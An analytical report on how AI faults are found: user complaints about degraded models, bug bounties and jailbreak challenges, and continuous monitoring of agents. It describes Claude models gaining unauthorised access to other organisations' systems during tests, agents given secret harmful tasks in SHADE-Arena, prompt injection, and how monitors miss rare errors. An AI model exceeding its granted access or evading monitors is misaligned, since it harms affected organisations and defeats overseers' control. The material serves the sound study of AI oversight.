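The misrouting bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The fix did not reach every platform until 18 September, 44 days after the bug began.

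Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations hadn't picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were hard to interpret because each bug had different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The word-selection bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

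User reports were useful even after the first repairs. Anthropic had already reversed the word-selection change for Haiku 3.5 when it noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug.

The 2026 faults followed much the same course, except that one began as a deliberate decision. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten long waits, and users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone. Anthropic therefore spent much of the 34 days changing its decision. The cause of the lost-reasoning bug, by contrast, took over a week to find and confirm. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and an unrelated display change hid it from staff in most sessions.

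According to the blog rentierdigital, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public report on 2 April with data from 6,852 sessions. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting five days later and fixed the lost-reasoning bug three days after that. The timing doesn't prove the report was decisive, but Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's public replies had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

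One reply is that users noticed first because the developer's own checks were weak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). The 2026 account partly supports this reply. A wider set of evaluations showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop in one test, and Anthropic removed the limit immediately. When Anthropic later had its models review the code change behind the lost-reasoning bug, the newer Opus 4.7 found the fault, though only with access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. As automated reviewers improve, fewer faults of this kind should reach users.

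### Between a complaint and a fix

A report can start as a thumbs-down, a feedback command or an angry post. Someone at the company then has to group it with similar reports, reproduce the fault, find the cause and reverse it. A complaint like "it got worse" gives an engineer almost nothing to reproduce. A model's output is also partly random, so a bad answer may be due to chance. In 2024, The Decoder reported a wave of complaints that Claude had gotten worse, and Anthropic replied that it had changed nothing and could find no widespread problem. After several such episodes, a company will be slower to believe the next wave of complaints.

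*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI followed up vague complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Complaints had grown since a new model came out in September 2025, but the company's main usage figures showed nothing wrong. The team changed its feedback command so that it could trace each report to the exact hardware involved, and began triaging more than 100 issues a day. It found several small faults but no single large cause. One of the faults made the model switch languages mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

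It also missed a fault in a release on 1 October, which had begun deleting settings that other programs use to find their software libraries. For a minority of users, calculations fell back to slower methods without warning, and one benchmark took 11 times as long. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch recounts tracing the fault and filing a report with steps to reproduce it on 8 January 2026. By this account, the fault had gone undiagnosed for 99 days. OpenAI accepted a fix the day after the report.

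Far fewer reports are enough when users can't mistake the damage, such as an empty home folder, for normal variation. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" (engineer Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison, 2026) of GPT-5.6 deleting files, and worked out how it usually happened.

Some reports never reach anyone who could fix the model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing when their models go wrong. They want reporting to cover every company between the developer and the user, and to take less effort for the person reporting.

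Even a quick fix may not last. The GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes companies correcting reported biases within hours, sometimes minutes. Changing a few words in the question often brought the bias back, and later model updates regularly undid whole groups of corrections. Users can't easily check whether a fix has worked. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user later wrote that they could not tell whether the problem had been fixed.

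### How many complaints it takes

Suppose a million people use a model each day and 100 of them normally complain. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total will typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 100). An operator might set an alarm at 130, which is three times that variation above the average. Chance alone would push the total past 130 less than once a year.

If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in 1,000 of those affected reports it, daily complaints rise from 100 to 108, which looks normal. If the fault spreads to 16% of users, it adds 160 complaints a day and triggers the alarm the same day. Both percentages come from Anthropic's misrouting bug, where they were shares of requests rather than users.

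The smaller fault shows up eventually. Over n days it adds 8n complaints, while the chance variation in the total grows only to 10√n. The extra complaints exceed three times that variation when 8n is greater than 30√n, which takes about two weeks. Real complaints vary more than this, because people react to news and copy one another. If the typical daily variation were 20, it would take eight weeks.

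Sorting user reports by symptom can reveal an error much sooner. If users report Thai characters in an English answer once every ten days on average, three such reports in one day would happen by chance about once in 18 years. But an operator who tracked 1,000 equally rare symptoms this way would get a false alarm roughly once a week.

### Pooling reports

Health agencies have done this kind of counting for decades. The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination, and analysts look for pairs of vaccine and illness that appear more often than expected. A single report proves very little, since people fall ill for many reasons.

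Dai and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would pool the reports over time and act when they formed a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the system and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure but sees little beyond the reports.

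Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned and requires a reply, so individual customers get answers. But the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the database as a whole, even though academics have found troubling patterns in it.

The usual objection to user reports is that the people who file them are not a representative sample. If one group reports one fault in 100 and another reports one in 1,000, equally common faults will look ten times as common in the first group. Drug safety analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing each problem's share of all reports. Suppose deleted files account for 4% of reports about a new AI model and 0.5% of reports about older models, a ratio of eight. If users of the new model are twice as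 likely to report every fault, its file-deletion reports and its total reports both double, so the ratio stays the same. The method fails when something, such as a news story about deleted files, encourages reports of one particular fault.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the reports. An operator can detect a sudden change even if the people reporting are unusual, but only if reporting habits stay fairly steady. Estimating how many people a fault has harmed, or which groups it harms most, also requires knowing who doesn't report. Dai and colleagues list this as an open research question. The vaccine system has also had trouble identifying who is most affected. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and only later analysis of the reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think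 that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

No statistical adjustment can recover a fault that nobody reports. People have little reason to complain about a harmless oddity. 9to5Mac describes how OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Users and employees could see it, but at first it was merely funny. Other faults are invisible to the person affected. A loan applicant can't tell that an algorithm has been rejecting similar people, and a patient may never learn that the advice they received was wrong.

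The hardest cases are faults that impair the user's own judgement. Around the time of the flattery update, Reddit threads described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of the cases had been going on for weeks, so the update couldn't fully explain them. By June 2025, OpenAI had published no post explicitly addressing them. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because of where the stories appeared. Likes and reposts on Twitter had shown that the flattery was widespread, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features presented one person's story at a time. Their proposal would also accept reports from people close to a user, such as someone whose partner a chatbot has been calling a "chosen one" for two weeks.

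## The case for paying outsiders to find faults

Ordinary users never run into some of the worst faults in an AI model. A safeguard may block a dangerous request in every natural wording and fail on one strange wording that nobody would type by accident. Someone who finds that wording while trying to misuse the model won't report it. Attackers already have a reason to search for such faults, so a developer that wants to hear about them first has to give other people a reason too, such as the payment a bug bounty offers.

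The argument for bounties also depends on the variety of testers. A company has only so many, and they tend to think alike. Outsiders with other skills will try inputs that the staff would not, so a bounty should uncover different faults as well as more of them.

### From report to repair

A bounty program starts with a policy that sets out which products people may test, which faults earn money and which methods are off limits. A researcher who finds a fault reports it privately, normally with steps to reproduce it. Staff then try to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and check whether someone else has already reported it. The company usually pays only the first person to report a fault, and pays more for serious ones.

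Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs the oldest security bounty still operating. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) tightened two of these steps. A report now earns a reward only if it includes a simple test case that reproduces the fault. Mozilla also reserves seven days for its automated tools to find a fault first, because duplicate reports had increased and some outsiders were competing with the tools to find the same faults.

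After triage, the company repairs the fault. Finders customarily keep the details private until a repair is available, but many set a deadline so that the company can't delay forever. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives companies 90 days. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Companies had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and declined to fix 14. Another 11 were still open, eight of them past the deadline. Project Zero's researchers are employees rather than bounty hunters, so these figures are evidence of how companies repair faults under a deadline, not of what bounties find.

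### What bounties have found in software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, which fits the idea that each outsider sees a few things that others miss.

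SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* adds detail from the same research. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google mostly paid $500 or $1,000, with rewards of up to about $10,000 for serious flaws. Each programme cost about as much as one extra member of the browser's security team. Google's rewarded 371 flaws in public versions of Chrome, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263. The comparison makes bounties look somewhat more cost-effective than they are, because it counts the rewards but not the wages of the staff who check the reports.

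A much larger study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), supports the argument about variety. It covers 25,358 valid reports of security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 in Firefox. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones, and the kinds of flaws they found differed significantly from those found by staff. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that accesses memory outside its allotted range, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released.

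The flaws that attackers used also differed from those that outsiders reported, though the comparison is rough because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 flaws that attackers had used. In Chromium, all 37 flaws used by attackers affected public versions, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the flaws used by attackers were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. A bounty can therefore produce many valid reports while directing much of the effort away from the flaws that attackers want.

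Chromium took an average of 81 days after the first report to patch a flaw in a public version, and Firefox took 74. A fifth of all flaws had a patch within five days, so some very slow repairs must have raised the averages.

A second person independently reported about 9% of the flaws in public versions. This figure can't be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Low overlap between two searches usually means many faults remain unfound, but patching also keeps the overlap low, because nobody can rediscover a flaw that has been fixed. The chance of a second report dropped steeply in the first few days and then declined slowly. Atefi and colleagues infer that the pool of easy flaws is limited and that others may stay hidden for a long time, like the Wikipedia hoaxes that survived their first day.

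Bounty programmes also turn up fewer faults as they age. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. Most finds typically came in a burst within weeks of launch. After that, weekly finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the programme's age. On this curve, a programme gets about 40% as many finds per week at 100 weeks as it did at 10. The running total grows as t^0.6, so unlike the curve in the simple model, it never levels off in a way that would suggest the searchers had found everything.

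The decline is partly due to researchers leaving. After a researcher has found several bugs in one programme, the odds of finding another fall faster than the rewards rise, so it makes sense to move to a newer programme. In a month when one more programme opened on HackerOne, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports. A programme may therefore stop receiving reports because researchers have stopped searching, even though faults remain. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing researchers back when a product changes substantially. AI developers could do this often because they frequently release new models.

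### Anthropic's public challenge

AI developers have mostly used red-team bounties to test their defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of filters that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs.

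In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

Anthropic opened the new version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight forbidden questions arranged as levels. The challenge drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced cash prizes only on the third day. All the successes came after that, but participants had also put in days of effort by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the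 money mattered.

The prototype's clean record doesn't establish that it was stronger than the version that failed. If searchers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

Some features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer counted as harmful, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update them if someone got through. But a real attacker has more than a week. Because the filters stayed the same, the challenge measured how long they took to break but not how long Anthropic would have taken to repair them.

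### OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI pays more for universal jailbreaks but searches for them in private. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* that it would turn its temporary biology bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its set of biosafety questions from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

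In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (March 2026) set out a separate programme for abuse and safety risks that may not count as conventional security flaws. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone's AI agent will read, causing the agent to leak that person's data or do something harmful. The programme also pays for reports of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information or let users get around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private campaigns.

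A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), criticises this safety bounty for paying little. The programme had made six awards since July 2025, and its average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The two figures cover different periods, and the post doesn't give the total paid. OpenAI announced the public programme eight months after July 2025, so some of the awards may predate the launch.

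The post gives three possible explanations for the low numbers: OpenAI's systems may be mostly robust, few people may know about the bounty, or the company may be interpreting its own rules narrowly to save money. The post describes the first as the most likely. Nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.

### Faults that bounties exclude

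Many AI companies don't invite outsiders to report faults. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six had no public channel for reporting any flaw. They classed 115 companies as silent about AI and 103 as restrictive, because they turned away AI reports or had no channel. Only 46 explained how to report AI faults. Some of the silent companies may accept such reports, but a researcher can't know that in advance.

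Policies that mention AI tend to cover faults that resemble ordinary security flaws and exclude faults in the model's output. The table shows how many policies list each kind of fault as in or out of scope.

| Fault | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
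| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The companies' most common reasons for excluding a fault were that it had no demonstrable impact on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. This is a reasonable argument against paying for each jailbreak, since a bounty doesn't lead to a correction if the company can't repair the fault. But most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content, so these policies often exclude the kind of failure that has caused trouble.

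Reproducibility rules also exclude some attacks. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 1% of the time fails that test, yet someone who can send it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The Effective Altruism Forum post therefore recommends a much lower threshold, and suggests that a single success might be enough. It also quotes the programme's terms, which allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

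A high threshold does make triage much less work. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. After a repair, they need to see the attack fail in another 300 attempts to be equally confident that the repair worked.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Publishing a biology jailbreak before a repair exists would give it to attackers, which is a strong reason to keep it confidential. But other developers' models may have the same weakness, and those developers can't fix it if they haven't heard about it. Confidential programmes also choose their participants, and Maillart and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer people searching.

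An outside researcher who tests a company's system may be breaking the law or the company's terms of use. A safe harbour clause reduces this risk because the company promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. They found a commitment to a response time in 65% and 31%, respectively.

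### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral disagreed in public over whether Cathedral had kept to the rules when it sent AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents had found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a fuller account from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, draws on The Washington Post's review of Cathedral's draft report. Cathedral's founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and the company sells AI security tools to government and business.

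Working under Anthropic's bug bounty, the agents got in through flaws in third-party commercial software. They reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral argued that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat its findings as a warning.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its systems, including some business contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent several days failing to break its own software before turning to the outside tools. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the bounty's rules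 and not truthfully disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and considered the problem significant. He thought that every company struggles to manage the risks of connected outside software, but that Anthropic could have done better.

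The headline figure of 12 hours is the time the agents took to find a way in, and if Anthropic's account is right, it leaves out days of failed attempts. Nobody has said how long the weakness had existed. Anthropic also says its monitors flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. If so, the bounty hunters found the weakness, but a monitor may have alerted the company first.

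The argument about the rules also matters to other researchers, because safe harbour normally protects only people who comply with a programme's terms. A finder whose conduct is in dispute can't rely on that protection.

### One report for many developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models currently has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies, incident databases and others. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified harms in incompatible ways. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these systems existed, or which one to use.

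FLARE-AI is an open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built to fix this. Its first questions classify the flaw and determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required. The form produces a standard report that software can read, and the researcher can send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. It also collects details that developers said they need, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. Most existing forms identify the model only by name.

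When five developers' models share a flaw, how soon the fifth developer learns of it may depend on whether the finder is willing to fill in five forms. A single shared form, if it works, should most help the developers who would otherwise have heard last. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use the form to report real flaws the researchers had found earlier. This tested how easily people can report a flaw, but not whether developers fix it sooner.

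A shared form can't remove the legal risk of reporting, but it can offer guidance. The hardest cases involve child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence may be a crime whatever the researcher's intentions. Only one of the 12 systems gave advice on this, and FLARE-AI adds some. Piao and colleagues also describe wider calls for legal protection for people who test AI systems, and for relays that pass reports along the supply chain.

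### When the clock starts

Bounty statistics normally measure the time from report to repair. If a company patches a four-year-old flaw five days after a researcher reports it, the published figure is five days. The averages of 81 days for Chromium and 74 days for Firefox are repair delays of this kind. If companies counted from each flaw's origin instead, a bounty that began to uncover very old flaws would raise the average detection delay even though it was working as intended.

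Companies can often work out when a flaw was introduced. Programmers can search a program's history for the change that caused it. An AI developer can run a reported attack against earlier versions of its model, if it has kept them, and find the first version that failed. If the attack works only some of the time, the developer would have to repeat it many times on each version. A public challenge on a new safeguard avoids this search because the time taken to find a flaw is measured from when the challenge opens.

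How many days it takes to find a fault depends on how many people are searching. Anthropic's filters lasted five days against 339 people and might have lasted months against 20. Hours of searching per find would be a fairer measure, and Anthropic's published figures work out to one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. OpenAI gave no such figure for its six safety awards. Six awards after 50,000 hours of searching would be good evidence that serious faults are rare, but six after 100 hours would suggest that many more remain.

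## The case for continuous monitoring

Users and bounty hunters can report only faults in systems they can access. AI companies also run agents internally, on their own code and experiments, where there are no customers to report faults. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour and about 60,000 in a week, so a weekly check could find an error tens of thousands of actions too late. Supporters of continuous monitoring conclude that only constant monitoring can allow action before the harm spreads.

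Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to outside testers, who until recently often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Some of the worst failures could come earlier, for example if a model in internal use tampered with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Apollo offers a monitoring product and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument.

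Continuous monitoring usually combines automated monitors with human reviewers. The monitor, now often a language model, reads an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and the reviewers read the cases it flags. Some companies have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. They can check whether the monitors and reviewers work as the company believes they do.

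A monitor can either block an action or report it afterwards, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two separately. Blocking stops an error before it takes effect, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Reporting afterwards avoids these interruptions but comes too late for actions that can't be undone.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It catches 90 of the 100 bad runs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, or about 111 false alarms for every bad run it catches.

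If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, finding one real case takes more than nine hours on average. Reading all 10,089 flags takes about 840 hours, so a company whose agents complete a million runs a day would need 105 reviewers working eight-hour days. With only 50, the queue would grow daily, and after 20 days a new flag would wait about 22 days to be read. The detection delay would then be about three weeks, even if the monitor had flagged the run within seconds.

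A higher catch rate barely helps, because even a monitor that caught every bad run would raise 100 false alarms for each real one. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one good run in 11,000. False alarms are also why companies hesitate to let a monitor block whatever it flags. This one would halt 9,999 good runs to stop 90 bad ones.

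Real errors can be far rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

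The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The known incidents served as a rough test of the search, as planted errors would, but there were only four. A search that catches only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that the search would spot a different kind of incident.

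### People who watch for rare events

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they reach. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested a similar assumption in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one became quicker to decide that an image contained none.

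Trained professionals have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test images. When radiologists saw the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Because real threats are rare, airports test their screeners with fake ones. In a practice called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately that it was a test, whether they report the item or miss it. The inserted images make threats seem less rare, which should keep screeners more alert. They also let the airport measure each screener's detection rate, which it couldn't do with real bombs because hardly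 any screener ever sees one. But a screener may get better at spotting the pictures in the software's library without getting better at spotting a new kind of weapon.

*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) provides some support for the effect on alertness. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets that followed. People also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target.

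An AI company could do the same with its reviewers. In the example above, about one flagged run in 112 is bad, which is close to the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers miss 30% of those, they recognise 63 of the 90 bad runs the monitor found. Adding 1,000 planted bad runs to the queue would give reviewers about 10% more to read and raise the share of bad runs to one in ten. At the 16% miss rate, reviewers would recognise 76 of the original 90.

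Another option is to have a second program reread the flagged runs before people see them. Suppose it also catches 90% of the bad runs it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would discard nine bad runs but leave people with only 181 runs to read, nearly half of them bad.

| Arrangement | Runs people read | Share that are bad | Bad runs people miss | Bad runs recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
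| One monitor | 10,089 | 0.9% | 30% | 63 |
| One monitor and 1,000 planted runs | 11,089 | 9.8% | 16% | 76 |
| Two monitors in a row | 181 | 45% | 7% | 75 |

The miss rates come from people glancing at pictures, so someone who spends five minutes reading a transcript may do better or worse. The figures for two monitors are optimistic, because a good run that looks suspicious to one program will often look suspicious to another. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the good runs it reread, people would have 1,081 runs to read instead of 181.

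Better monitors can also make reviewers less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI tools of differing quality. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on each application and accepted its recommendation more often. They were less accurate than recruiters with the worse tool, who had kept checking. A reviewer whose monitor is nearly always right has a similar reason to stop reading closely, although choosing applicants isn't the same as looking for dangerous behaviour. Planted runs would at least show the company when reviewers had stopped reading closely.

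### AI critics and planted bugs

If people tire and programs don't, a company might let AI do more of the reviewing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. A model trained to criticise code caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while people paid to review the code caught about 25%. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

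OpenAI later used a successor to that critic on real code. Its *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes an automated reviewer that can read a whole project and run the code. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers ignore or switch off a tool that often wastes their time. When the reviewer commented on a change at OpenAI, the programmer altered the code in just over half of the cases. This is good evidence that many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't show what share of bugs the reviewer caught, because nobody planted bugs in the code to count how many it missed.

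Among tests of monitors that watch agents, *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2024 test, but it plants a harmful task instead of a bug. It gave AI agents an ordinary job together with a secret harmful one, and asked other models to tell these runs from honest ones. The best monitor scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that, given one harmful run and one honest run, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time.

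A score of 0.87 means much weaker detection than the 90% in the arithmetic above. If the monitor's suspicion scores for honest and harmful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 23% of harmful runs when it wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate would take a score of about 0.995. Both monitors and the agents they watch have improved since mid-2025.

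METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a similar test in which a model had to flag agents that were pursuing a second task alongside their assigned software task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), accuracy depended on how strong the monitor's model was relative to the agent's. A monitor's score therefore goes out of date when a company starts running a stronger agent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

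Tests like these measure how well a monitor judges the runs it receives, but a company also needs to know whether every run reaches the monitor. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. OpenAI says it has since patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards.

### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

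In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators read the material and publish their conclusions.

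The METR team had six people, who were given company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

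In its first large assessment under this access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. If they had spent all of those roughly 1,100 hours reading transcripts at five minutes each, they would have read about 13,000, or 0.003% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for its incident report. A team of this size can't watch a company's agents, but it can examine how the company watches them and compare the company's public statements with its internal evidence.

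The comparison turned up a discrepancy in how Anthropic described the effect of AI on its research speed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Finding the discrepancy required reading both versions, which no user or bounty hunter could have done.

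METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is quick for an outside review but slow for a warning that a threshold may have been crossed.

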